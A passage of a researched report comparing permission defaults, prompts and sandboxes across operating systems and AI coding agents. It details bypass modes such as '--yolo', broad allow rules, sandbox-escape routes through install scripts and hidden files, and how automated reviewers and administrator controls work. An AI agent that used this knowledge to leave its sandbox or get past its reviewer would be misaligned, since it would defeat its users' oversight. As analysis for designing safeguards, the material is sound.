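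If dangerous requests are that rare, most real refusals must have other causes, such as a change of mind or a command that wouldn't have done what the user wanted. So a 97% approval rate isn't evidence of care either. A low approval rate isn't evidence of it, since Chrome users who refuse nine out of ten notification requests may do so by reflex.

The browsers' malware warnings don't have this problem because nearly all of them were correct. Almost every click past one was a mistake, so the click-through rate measures *m* directly. For most permission prompts, researchers can measure *m* only by planting requests they know to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

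Some prompts, such as the malware warnings, protect most of the people who see them, although some researchers have concluded from studies of frequent, mostly harmless requests that prompts are useless. The malware warnings were rare for most people, almost always right, and named a specific danger. They were also easy to obey, because people could usually find what they wanted on another website. UAC prompts, by contrast, appeared in half of Vista's early sessions, usually because of something the user had just chosen to do, and refusing one stopped the task.

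The experiments on repetition give good evidence that showing prompts less often helps, and Wijesekera and colleagues' results suggest that timing also helps. None of these studies varied frequency, wording and the consequences of refusing separately while people faced a real danger, so they can't show how much each contributes. They do give designers a reason to remove unnecessary prompts before rewording the rest, because people give even a well-designed warning less attention each time they see it unnecessarily.

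## Comparing platforms: what changed developers and what changed users

Microsoft, Google and Apple changed defaults, prompts, store rules and programming tools within a few years of each other, so the effects of each change are hard to separate. Nobody can release Vista again without its elevation prompts to see whether developers would still have fixed their programs. Comparing platforms is rougher than an experiment that changes only one prompt, but it can show what happened where a possible cause was missing.

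| Possible cause | Windows UAC | Android runtime permissions | iOS | Mac App Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed default | Yes, for almost all Vista users | Yes, but at first only for apps that targeted Android 6.0 | No, Apple restricted apps from the start | Yes, but only inside the store |
| Prompts that embarrassed software makers | Yes | Yes, though mildly | Only for some data, from 2012 | Few, because the file chooser replaced many of them |
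| Platform gatekeeper | No | Yes, once Google set a minimum target in 2018 | Yes | Yes, but developers could sell elsewhere |
| Compatibility layer | Shims and redirected files | Older apps kept the old permission list | Not needed | None, but older apps were exempt |
| Fresh platform | No | No, Android already had seven years of apps | Yes | No |
| Security crisis beforehand | Worms from 2001 to 2003 | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |
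| Better tools for developers | A diagnostic tool and a travelling laboratory | Comparisons with similar apps, from 2017 | Tools made for sandboxed apps from the start | Security-scoped bookmarks, which arrived late |
| Observed change | 78% fewer programs causing prompts by August 2008 | 6% fewer non-essential permissions in apps that moved early; over 150,000 more apps moved in 2018 | Every third-party app in a sandbox | 94% of store apps sandboxed in 2017–2018, compared with 11% on MacUpdate |

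The last row shows that both platforms where nearly every app ended up in a sandbox had a gatekeeper from the start. It can't be used to rank the platforms, because a program that stops causing prompts may still read all the user's files.

### Users mostly keep the default

Research outside computing gives some idea of how strong a default can be. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out. The studies had 73,675 participants and covered choices as different as HPV vaccination and electricity pricing. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

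The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, 10 found no significant effect, and 2 found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular default. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and they worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

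Researchers often leave weak results unpublished, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary so much. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed studies of many kinds of nudges, including defaults, and put the average effect at only 0.04 standard deviations. The research blog Data Colada argued that an average over such different studies is meaningless, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also criticises the reanalysis for making the average its main finding. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the 27-point average.

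On Vista, UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions. The Linux security system SELinux is a second test of whether people leave protections on, because it has a reputation for being the first thing an administrator turns off. It limits what each program may do, even one running as root. Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, has enabled SELinux by default since 2004, and Red Hat's commercial version has since 2005.

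In February 2008, Fedora's hardware survey, Smolt, listed SELinux as enabled on 94% of computers running Fedora 8, according to Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*. The figure for all 347,347 computers was only 46.7%, which seemed to confirm SELinux's reputation. But Morris pointed out that this total included older systems, and the survey had collected SELinux data only since Fedora 8. In July 2010, the figure for all computers in the survey was 68.9%, according to Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*. In the same discussion, Gaudreault (2010) noted that another 18.7% were listed as "Unknown", which leaves about 12% with SELinux off, the same as the share of Vista's consumer sessions without UAC.

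Both figures may overstate SELinux's use. The survey included only computers whose owners opted in, and Nemoy (2008) estimated that it covered about 10% of Fedora's users. "Enabled" also included permissive mode, in which SELinux logs forbidden actions without blocking them. A survey of Fedora computers is also weak evidence about company servers. In *selinux on/off percentage*, a post to the mailing list of CentOS, a free system built from Red Hat's code, Mikesell (2012) asked whether anyone had measured how much of administrators' time SELinux took.

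### When the default blocks a task

Someone enrolled in a pension by default can forget about it. A user whose programs keep failing under SELinux has to decide after every failure whether to keep it on, but needs to turn it off only once. If each failure has a 1% chance of making a user disable SELinux for good, about 10% of users will have disabled it after 10 failures, and 63% after 100. A default that interferes with a daily task can therefore lose most of its users even if any single failure is unlikely to make them turn it off.

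The meta-analysis didn't test this, but accounts from Fedora's developers fit it. In the 2010 discussion, the developer Pádraig Brady wrote that nobody he knew enabled SELinux, and he always turned it off after testing because it reported hundreds of errors. Gaudreault replied that so many errors probably meant Brady's files had the wrong security labels, which a restart could repair. Brady called the situation "a bit of a catch 22". Developers who turn SELinux off don't notice when their packages break under it, so users who leave it on run into the faults and have a reason to turn it off too. Sundaram answered that anyone who maintained a package without testing it under SELinux was not doing a good job, but Fedora relied on its volunteers to share that view.

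Google put the same mechanism into Android but gave users no way to turn it off. SELinux only logged violations in Android 4.3, released in 2013, but a year later Android 5.0 enforced its rules on every process. Under Google's compatibility requirements, phone makers must keep it on. The lack of an off switch only partly explains its success. Google and the phone makers also knew which system programs a phone would run, and could correct the rules before selling it. Fedora's developers had to write rules for computers on which people might install anything.

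### Developers build for the system they test on

Developers are less likely than users to keep a default setting. Many app makers put off adopting Android's runtime permissions while Google allowed it, and Xcode's sandbox setting did little to get Mac apps sold outside the App Store sandboxed. Developers work with these settings as part of their job, and a developer whose feature fails in the sandbox has an obvious reason to turn the sandbox off.

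A default can shape software even when developers never have a reason to look at it. *Containers* package a program with everything it needs and run it partly isolated from the rest of the computer. Docker, which made them popular after 2013, runs a container's program as root unless someone chooses another user. Root in a container lacks some of root's usual powers, but by default it is the same user as root on the host computer, so an attacker who breaks out of the container may be able to take over the machine. Since 2016, Docker has had an option to map a container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, but it is off by default.

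Containers that ran as root worked, so developers had no reason to find out whether they needed root. Red Hat's OpenShift, a system for running containers on many servers, assigns them an ordinary user ID by default. A container whose program expects to write to root's folders fails there until somebody changes it. Programs written on Windows XP administrator accounts failed similarly on standard accounts.

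### Tools help people who already mean to use them

OpenBSD is a small, free operating system whose developers prioritize security. Its `pledge` function lets a program declare the kinds of operation it will need, such as reading files or using the terminal. If the program later attempts anything else, the system normally kills it. A companion function, `unveil`, limits the folders the program can reach. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* counted how many programs used such functions on four systems in 2023.

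| System | Sandboxed processes running after startup | Packages that call sandbox functions directly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 33 of 36 (92%) | 1.5% |
| Fedora | 16 of 137 (12%) | 0.6% |
| FreeBSD | 3 of 47 (6%) | 0.1% |
| Debian | 5 of 120 (4%) | 0.7% |

OpenBSD may have succeeded at startup because `pledge` is easy to use. It takes less code than Linux's equivalent, Seccomp. The developer of a small server called gmid needed 549 lines for Seccomp and 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`. But FreeBSD's Capsicum took only 28 lines, and FreeBSD had the lowest share of packages using a sandbox. Line counts leave out some of the work, since gmid's developer also had to split the server into two processes to use Seccomp or Capsicum.

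A better explanation is that OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel and the basic programs together, so they could add `pledge` to those programs themselves. Fedora and Debian assemble their systems from many separate projects. `pledge` was as easy to use in packages from other developers as in OpenBSD's own programs, but hardly any of those developers used it. The two columns are not fully comparable, because the packages include documentation and other things that don't need a sandbox, while programs that start with the computer often use the network. But the other three systems also start such programs, and few of theirs were sandboxed.

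Harder tools also lead to mistakes. *Threadbox* (2025) describes a study in which experienced developers tried to build sandboxes with Seccomp, and some of them allowed more operations than their programs needed. But Seccomp can also be used to set tight limits. The filter for the network tool arping allows only 9 system calls, or requests to the kernel, while the most basic `pledge` promise alone allows 69. Determined developers can restrict a program even with an awkward tool, but making the tool easier doesn't give other developers a reason to use it.

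### Embarrassment works when the fix is cheap

UAC's prompts gave developers a reason, and many of the programs needed only a small fix.

Linux software stores create a similar embarrassment by warning users about apps with broad permissions. *Flatpak*, a format for distributing Linux apps, runs each one in a sandbox, and its main store is Flathub. An app can ask for files through *portals*, which display a dialog outside the app, much like the file chooser on a Mac. The person who packages the app can also declare *static permissions*, which apply from installation and can include access to the whole home folder.

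In *App has "Unsafe" rating on Flathub*, a developer complained about the "big red scary" flag on an app with access to the home folder. The developer wrote that the app would be unusable without this access and asked for a milder warning. One complaint doesn't show how developers usually react, but the warning clearly embarrassed this developer without leading to a narrower permission. Google's warnings about unusual Android permissions had a similar limit. Developers removed most of the flagged requests for the list of accounts but few of those for the camera.

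Packagers may have even less choice. On Flathub, the packager and the developer are often different people, and only someone who can change the app's code can make it use portals. A packager may therefore see an embarrassing label on an app without being able to fix what caused it.

### A gatekeeper has to be willing to refuse

The best evidence about gatekeepers comes from comparing versions of the same app distributed in two places. On the Mac, most developers who sandboxed an app for Apple's store left the sandbox out of its MacUpdate version, so the difference can't be explained simply by some developers being more careful than others. Linux allows a similar comparison because many apps are available both as Flatpaks and as Snaps, a rival format from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

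*A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) compared the Flatpak and Snap versions of 283 apps. Of the Flatpak versions, 41.7% had enough access to the user's files to escape the sandbox. For example, an app could add a command to a hidden file that the system reads whenever the user opens a terminal, and the command would run with no restrictions. Only 9.9% of the Snap versions ran unconfined. Canonical must approve each unconfined Snap by hand, and Dunlap and colleagues think this is probably why fewer Snaps had access to the whole file system.

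Part of the difference is technical, because a Snap with the home-folder permission cannot reach hidden files there. This restriction protects the system's settings better than the user's documents. Of the sandboxed Snaps, 78% had that permission, so most could still read a folder of photos.

The researchers also tested apps by hand where the Snap and Flatpak versions requested different kinds of access. They found 37 Snaps with network access they did not seem to need, compared with 5 Flatpaks. Fifteen of the 37 Snaps came from KDE, a large family of Linux programs, and those 15 all requested the same permissions, as if someone had copied one list into each. In other cases packagers had granted too little access. The Flatpak of the password manager NordPass couldn't access the file a user wanted to import.

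Flathub could refuse apps with broad access, but at first its community chose not to be strict. Catanzaro (2025), in *Fedora Must (Carefully) Embrace Flathub*, calls this leniency "originally a good idea", because it made apps easy to package and helped Flathub become popular. The Flatpak community had expected to tighten the rules later, but he writes that after a decade the goal "is not within reach". Even the image viewer from GNOME, the desktop project he contributes to, needs exceptions to the sandbox to work properly. He wants Flathub to start rewarding developers who remove exceptions now, and to penalise those who keep them within about five years.

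Blaede's *Flathub Safety* gives a more favourable account. Reviewers ask submitters to justify broad permissions, and Flathub holds any update that changes them until a person has checked it. Dunlap and colleagues also found some improvement between September 2020 and July 2021. About 30% of the apps changed their permissions, and around 90% of the permissions packagers added were narrow. Signal's messaging app, for instance, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to particular folders within it. Catanzaro agrees that a Flatpak is much safer than an ordinary Linux program if it stays in its sandbox, but doubts that Flathub allows only the narrowest permissions an app needs.

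Flathub's growth has not settled the question. Flathub's *2025 Year in Review* reports 3,252 apps and 439.6 million downloads, 22% more than in 2024. Tightening the rules also depends on developers writing better portals. Wick's *Flatpak and Portals* described Flatpak itself as stagnant in 2025, with proposed features waiting months or years.

A firmer rule might keep more apps up to date. Flatpak apps rely on shared collections of software called runtimes, which stop receiving security fixes after a year or two. Catanzaro counted 994 of 3,438 apps (29%) on runtimes that no longer received fixes. Flathub once refused to build such apps but later dropped the rule. Google Play, by contrast, still raises its minimum target version every year.

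A strict rule also needs to cover the places where customers can get the same software. Some Mac developers left Apple's store and kept selling elsewhere, but an iPhone developer who left the App Store could reach almost no customers.

### Old software

Compatibility layers did more to help users than to change how developers wrote software. Microsoft's shims gave people less reason to turn UAC off, but also gave developers less reason to fix their programs. Google's target-version rules had the same effect until Google set a minimum target version. The Mac App Store offered no equivalent for apps that couldn't work in the sandbox, and some of them left. A platform owner can ease the change for old software or force developers to adapt quickly, and the choice depends partly on whether developers can take their software elsewhere.

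A new platform avoids this problem, but Windows 8 shows that a new kind of app is not enough while customers can still install unrestricted programs on the same computer. Customers had no such alternative on the early iPhone and Android. But even on a new platform, developers can request more permissions than their apps need. Felt and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in their 2010 sample were overprivileged, only two years after Android went on sale.

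### Security crises

The worms of 2001 to 2003 pushed Microsoft to put security first, but home users' accounts did not change until Vista in 2007. Apple announced compulsory sandboxing for apps in its Mac store without having had a comparable outbreak. A crisis therefore seems neither necessary nor enough to move a platform towards least privilege.

It can still affect what a company does and when. In February 2012, users learned that the social network Path had been uploading their iPhone contacts, and Apple promised within days to require permission. Apple added the prompts in iOS 6 that autumn. In both examples the pressure fell on the platform's owner, and developers felt it only through the changes the owner made.

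### Causes that arrived together

On the iPhone, third-party apps, the sandbox and Apple's control of distribution all arrived in July 2008, on a platform with no official older apps, so the iPhone's history alone can't show which of these mattered most. Android provides some evidence, because Google isolated every app from the start but controlled distribution much less tightly. A new platform and a kernel that enforces the separation were apparently enough to keep apps out of each other's private files. Large reductions in what apps could request came later, when Google enforced rules through its store. Apple's recent concessions in the European Union and Japan also separate the sandbox from Apple's control of distribution, since apps from other stores still run in the sandbox, although Apple continues to check them.

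Vista's new default, its prompts, its shims and Microsoft's help for developers all arrived around the same release, so their effects can't be separated in the same way. Whatever part of the 78% fall in programs causing prompts was due to Microsoft can only be attributed to these changes together. App Tracking Transparency has the same problem.

Android's runtime permissions also combined a new default with new prompts. But Google's minimum target version came almost three years later, so its effect is easier to separate from theirs.

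## What AI agents may do by default

Companies that make AI agents have chosen different defaults for much the same work. As of December 2026, a new user of Anthropic's Claude Code gets no sandbox, and an automated reviewer checks what the agent does. A new user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets a sandbox and approves or denies any request to go beyond it. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot starts without a sandbox and asks the user for approval.

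Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in spring 2026, but some have changed since. At the time, for example, Claude Code asked before writing to a project's files. The table therefore uses the companies' later documentation where possible. The entries for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Google's Gemini CLI are still based mostly on the study. (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people use by typing commands.) The ChatGPT desktop app represents agents for consumers.

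| Agent, and date of the evidence | Files | Network | Sandbox | Who approves exceptions | Bypass setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (December 2026) | Anything the user can reach, subject to review | Open, subject to review | Off | Automated reviewer, then the user after repeated blocks | `bypassPermissions` |
| Codex (November 2026) | Reads widely; writes in the project and temporary folders | Off | On | User | Full Access, or `--yolo` |
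| Cursor (spring 2026) | Built-in tools read and write inside and outside the project | Limited inside the sandbox | On for commands, with an offer to rerun failed ones outside it | User | Run Everything |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (November 2026) | Project and temporary folders | User approves each new address | Off | User | Allow all, or `--yolo` |
| Gemini CLI (spring 2026) | Built-in tools stay in the project and ask before writing | No limit on a command the user approves | Off | User | `--yolo` |
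| ChatGPT desktop app (September 2026) | Reads and edits its workspace | Asks first | On | User | Full access, hidden until the user enables it |

Codex and Copilot CLI both keep the agent's changes mainly to the project folder. Codex has the operating system block any other write, while Copilot's harness looks for file paths in the text of each command before running it. GitHub warns that this can miss a path inside a complicated command or a custom variable. Copilot's check on web addresses has the same weakness, because a command may read an address from a file.

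A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's actions. Cursor's sandbox covered shell commands, the text commands an agent sends to the operating system, but the agent's built-in file tools could work outside the project without asking. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a similar limit in Claude Code's optional sandbox, which restricts shell commands but not MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools) or the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. Sandboxed commands can write only to a few folders, but they can read most of the machine, including the keys a programmer uses to log in to other computers, unless the user blocks those files.

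### Installing one package in Codex

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two controls that work together in Codex. The sandbox determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox is set to `workspace-write`, which lets the agent change files in the workspace, usually the project folder. The default approval policy is `on-request`, so Codex asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Network access is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

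Suppose someone asks Codex to add a chart to a website, and the chart needs a package of code published by other programmers. The agent first adds the package's name to a file in the project. The sandbox allows this, so the user sees no prompt. The agent then runs `npm install`, which starts a package manager to download the package. The package manager inherits the sandbox's limits, so it can write to the project folder but cannot connect to the server that holds the package.

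Codex now asks the user for permission to go beyond the sandbox. The user can approve the action once or, as OpenAI explains, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. If the user agrees, the package manager downloads the package and the agent starts on the chart. If the user refuses, the agent has to draw the chart with code already on the computer.

The approval may cover more than the download. Codex can ask to run the whole command outside the sandbox, which removes the limits on file access as well as network access. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, and these would then have the user's ordinary rights. Zhong and colleagues describe such an attack, in which a malicious package reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings. Approving an elevation prompt on Windows can likewise grant more than the task needs.

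A user can avoid this by allowing the sandbox to connect only to the package website. The installation script would still run, but it could not change files outside the project or send a stolen key to an attacker's own server. This takes some configuration, and the installation may still fail because some package managers also write to shared folders outside the project. Codex lets users add those folders to the places it can write.

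The same installation goes differently if the user changes one setting. With the approval policy on `never` and the sandbox still on, the download fails without a prompt. With the sandbox off, the package manager connects immediately, because there is no sandbox boundary that would require approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its automated reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant": the sandbox stays the same, but a second agent answers the request instead of the user.

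Separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals let people reduce the number of prompts without removing every limit. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, which the company published, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, although the proportion depends on the work and the configuration. Without a sandbox, the user or the reviewer would have to recognise every dangerous command among the 10,000.

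Bypass modes skip approval prompts, but they differ in whether they also turn off the sandbox. Full Access in Codex removes both. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which includes Copilot, "Allow all" skips the prompts but leaves the sandbox on if the user has enabled it, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The sandbox is off by default, so most people who choose "Allow all" probably have neither protection.

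VS Code's default also depends on where the agent works. If a user gives an agent a *worktree*, a separate working copy of the project, the session always uses "Allow all". The copy keeps the agent's edits away from the files the user is working on, but without a sandbox the agent's commands can still reach the rest of the user's files.

### How the bypass got its name

Early coding agents asked permission for almost everything. A programmer who wanted one to fix a failing test might have to approve the edit, then the command that ran the test, then the next edit. Claude Code's Manual mode still works this way, stopping before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

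Companies soon offered a way to skip the questions, and "yolo", short for "you only live once", became a standard name for it. Cursor had a "yolo mode" by early 2025, and Google released Gemini CLI that June with a `--yolo` option. OpenAI named its bypass `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, but by October 2025 people could type the much shorter `--yolo` instead. Copilot CLI also accepts `--yolo`, and VS Code has the commands `/yolo` and `/disableYolo`.

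Some products make the bypass harder to reach. VS Code shows a warning the first time someone selects "Allow all". According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app shows full access in the permissions menu only after the user enables it in the settings, and the user must then still select it. This extra step could keep some people on the default, as Vista's hard-to-find UAC setting may have done, but programmers can still turn on the bypass with a single command-line option.

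Names have also misled people into thinking an option was less restricted than it was. Codex had an option called `--full-auto`, which sounded like a bypass but kept the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an independent blog post, reports that OpenAI phased it out during 2026. Scripts that relied on it have to specify the sandbox setting and the approval policy separately.

### Sandboxes, then reviewers

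Companies turned to sandboxes in 2025 so that their agents could ask for permission less often. *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), part of Codex's documentation from that August, describes a default in which the agent works freely in the project folder and asks before it leaves the folder or uses the network. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, but it was off by default and still is in December 2026. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows.

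Sandboxes have interfered with legitimate work, which gives companies a reason to leave them off. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking software tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses then offered to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed people to disable the sandbox.

In 2026, companies began to replace the person who answers approval prompts. OpenAI introduced an experimental reviewer in Codex in March, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), and released Auto-review in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, explains that users had previously chosen between frequent approvals and Full Access, and that frustration with the approvals led people to switch to Full Access. OpenAI made Auto-review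 optional and kept the user as the default reviewer.

Anthropic went further by making its automated reviewer the default for some customers. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in *auto mode*, which uses the reviewer. Enterprise customers and those who paid for the model through Anthropic's API still had to choose it. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions on the command line and in VS Code in auto mode on every plan, unless a user or administrator has set a different mode.

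The change did not automatically apply to users who had already set another default. Anthropic told them they might see a single prompt asking whether to switch, so a user who had made bypass mode the default could keep it. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let an agent run any code, such as a rule that permits every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the reviewer. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

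In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended automated review from programmers to people who may never have used a command line.

GitHub (2026) chose a more cautious design for *assisted permissions*, which it made generally available on 26 October in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and VS Code. A language model evaluates each request to run a command, use a file location or open a web address, approves only those it classifies as clearly safe, and passes the rest to the user. The feature is optional, so new users start with manual approval unless their employer has chosen another default.

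These reviewers respond differently to actions they don't approve. Claude Code blocks the action and the agent looks for another way, but the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex instructs the agent to find a safer method or stop and ask, and interrupts the agent's current work after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Copilot shows the user an ordinary approval prompt when its reviewer is uncertain. These extra interruptions let a person decide the doubtful cases, which helps only if people read those prompts more carefully than they read the old ones.

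The reviewers also check different shares of an agent's work. Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox and a few other actions that need approval. Claude Code normally has no sandbox, so its reviewer has to catch dangerous commands that Codex's sandbox would block without evaluating them. In companies' tests, the reviewers' success rates vary by product.

OpenAI also removed the approval setting closest to the original arrangement. Under this setting, called `untrusted`, Codex asked before running any command not on a trusted list. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* dates the removal to 20 August 2026, six days after Anthropic's change. Users can still write a rule that makes Codex ask before running a particular command, such as one that publishes code.

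A later Codex release made the sandbox stricter on Linux and Windows, according to the same post. Previously, the sandbox allowed access when it could not determine whether a rule covered a file location. It now denies access in such cases, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. Automated jobs that had relied on the earlier behavior could start to fail as a result.

### What an employer can forbid

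A default only sets how a session starts, so a company that wants to prevent bypass mode has to forbid it. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to do this for Copilot CLI and VS Code with one entry in a settings file, as GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains. Copilot downloads the file when an employee signs in and refreshes it every hour. The file's settings override the employee's own, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

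In July, GitHub (2026) extended these controls to the Copilot app and to Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's computers. In October it let administrators require the sandbox, and then let them forbid "Allow all" while keeping assisted permissions available. An administrator can also set the starting mode and still let employees switch to any other mode the company permits.

Administrators have similar powers over the other two main coding agents. In Codex they can rule out full access and stop employees from turning off approvals. In Claude Code they can forbid bypass mode, choose the starting mode or disable auto mode. The health company Garner Health used these controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

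A ban in one agent does not stop an employee from using another. GitHub calls any program outside a company's policy "a gap". VS Code can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but those two agents' permission modes do not follow Copilot's rules. VS Code closes this gap by disabling both entirely when an employer's Copilot settings apply. An employee who can install software might still run either agent outside VS Code, and a programmer working alone has no administrator to forbid anything.

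### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

Agents usually run under the user's account, so the operating system cannot easily distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows 11 feature that gives an agent its own account with ordinary rights, much as Android gives each app its own user ID. The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate session with its own desktop, where it can click and type in programs while the user does something else.

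The separate account lets Windows give an agent access to some of the user's folders but not others, and record which actions the agent took. In the November 2025 preview, the feature was off until an administrator enabled it. Agents could then get access to the user's main personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. This limit keeps agents out of the hidden folders where programs store login keys, but the personal folders hold much of what a home user would least like to lose.

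Agent workspace suits agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. In June 2026, Microsoft announced the Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC) for agents that run commands. A harness gives MXC one list of limits on files, the network and credentials, and MXC translates it into the controls built into Windows, macOS or Linux. Without a tool like MXC, each company has to build its own sandbox for each system. OpenAI has done this, as *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes, but Anthropic has not built one for Windows.

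GitHub (2026) announced on 7 October that a sandbox built on MXC was generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and some VS Code sessions, at no extra cost. Two weeks earlier, the version in the Copilot app was still in preview and off by default, and users had to enable it for each project (GitHub, 2026). If the operating system cannot enforce the sandbox's limits, the command fails instead of running without them.

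Windows support is less settled than GitHub's announcement suggests. In November, Microsoft's documentation for VS Code still listed the editor's sandbox as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows. MXC also restricts an agent only when the harness uses it, whereas Android's kernel isolates every app regardless of what the developer wants.

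## How people set and answer agent permissions

Many people loosen their coding agent's default permissions. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code from mid-2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash, the shell where the agent runs its commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command.

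The 62% combines very different choices. Someone who once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, counts the same as someone who turns off every check each morning. The 25% is a share of sessions, so it gives more weight to heavy users, who auto-approve actions more often than newcomers do. The share of people who regularly use bypass mode is probably lower than 25%.

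Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. Anthropic had put the rate at 93% in March, so refusals fell from about 7 in 100 prompts to 3 in less than five months. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer unwanted requests. The mix of people answering prompts also changed, because some had switched to auto mode, which was new in March.

Users don't click Yes to everything. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger task. The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention, though, because a plan may need changes far more often than a command is dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe the intended result in ordinary language, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better one.

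### What a rule for Python allows

Suppose an agent shrinks a user's photos by running a script called `resize.py`. The user gets tired of approving `python resize.py` and adds the rule `Bash(python *)`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares a rule with the text of the command, and the asterisk stands for any text. The rule therefore covers `python upload.py`, even if the agent wrote that script a minute ago. It also covers `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('Pictures')"`, which deletes the folder Pictures.

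Claude Code splits chained commands, so the Python rule would not approve `python resize.py && rm -r Pictures`, because the second half is a separate deletion command. But the rule doesn't limit what a Python program does, and the program can delete files, send them over the network or start any other program on the computer. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the agent can now do almost anything the user's account can do.

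If a user clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the rule for every future session in that project. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, even though file edits are usually easier to undo than shell commands.

Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, programs such as Python and Node that run whatever code they receive. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users have a broad rule, out of the 49.5% who have any rule, so hardly anyone with a rule has only narrow ones. In the second, about 24% of active users have a broad rule.

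A count from outside the company gives lower figures. In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published results from 18,470 Claude Code permission files it had collected from public GitHub projects.

| Command allowed with any arguments | Share of files | What the command can do |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, but also delete them or run other programs |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
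| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any website |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send changes to a shared copy of the code |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python code |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript code |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

At most 31.5% of files have any of the last three rules, and the share is lower if some files have more than one. But a programmer usually has several projects, each with its own file, so the share of people with a broad rule in at least one file could be much higher. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of shared projects. Those who published them may be less careful or may have been working on hobby projects.

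Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. People added permissions when a prompt annoyed them, but nothing reminded them to add prohibitions. Claude Code may also have suggested some of the broad rules. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which could cover a command with any arguments. Claude Code's current documentation describes tighter limits. For example, a general rule for `find` no longer covers using it to delete files or run other programs.

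### OpenAI's staff did much the same

OpenAI found similar habits among people who build AI. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that a "sizable minority" of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One user had set Codex to always allow `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex agent without approvals or a sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests drive users to Full Access. They argue that the requests also lead users to write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing. Many of the requests were for ordinary network connections or simple Python scripts, and a background task could be held up until its owner came back to answer.

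OpenAI didn't publish how many people did each of these things. It also had a reason to emphasise the burden of approvals, because it was introducing an automated reviewer that would reduce their number. Anthropic had the same reason when it reported that the payroll company Gusto had adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions altogether. Still, many of OpenAI's staff probably knew what a Python rule permits, so better explanations alone would not have stopped them from writing one.

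### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

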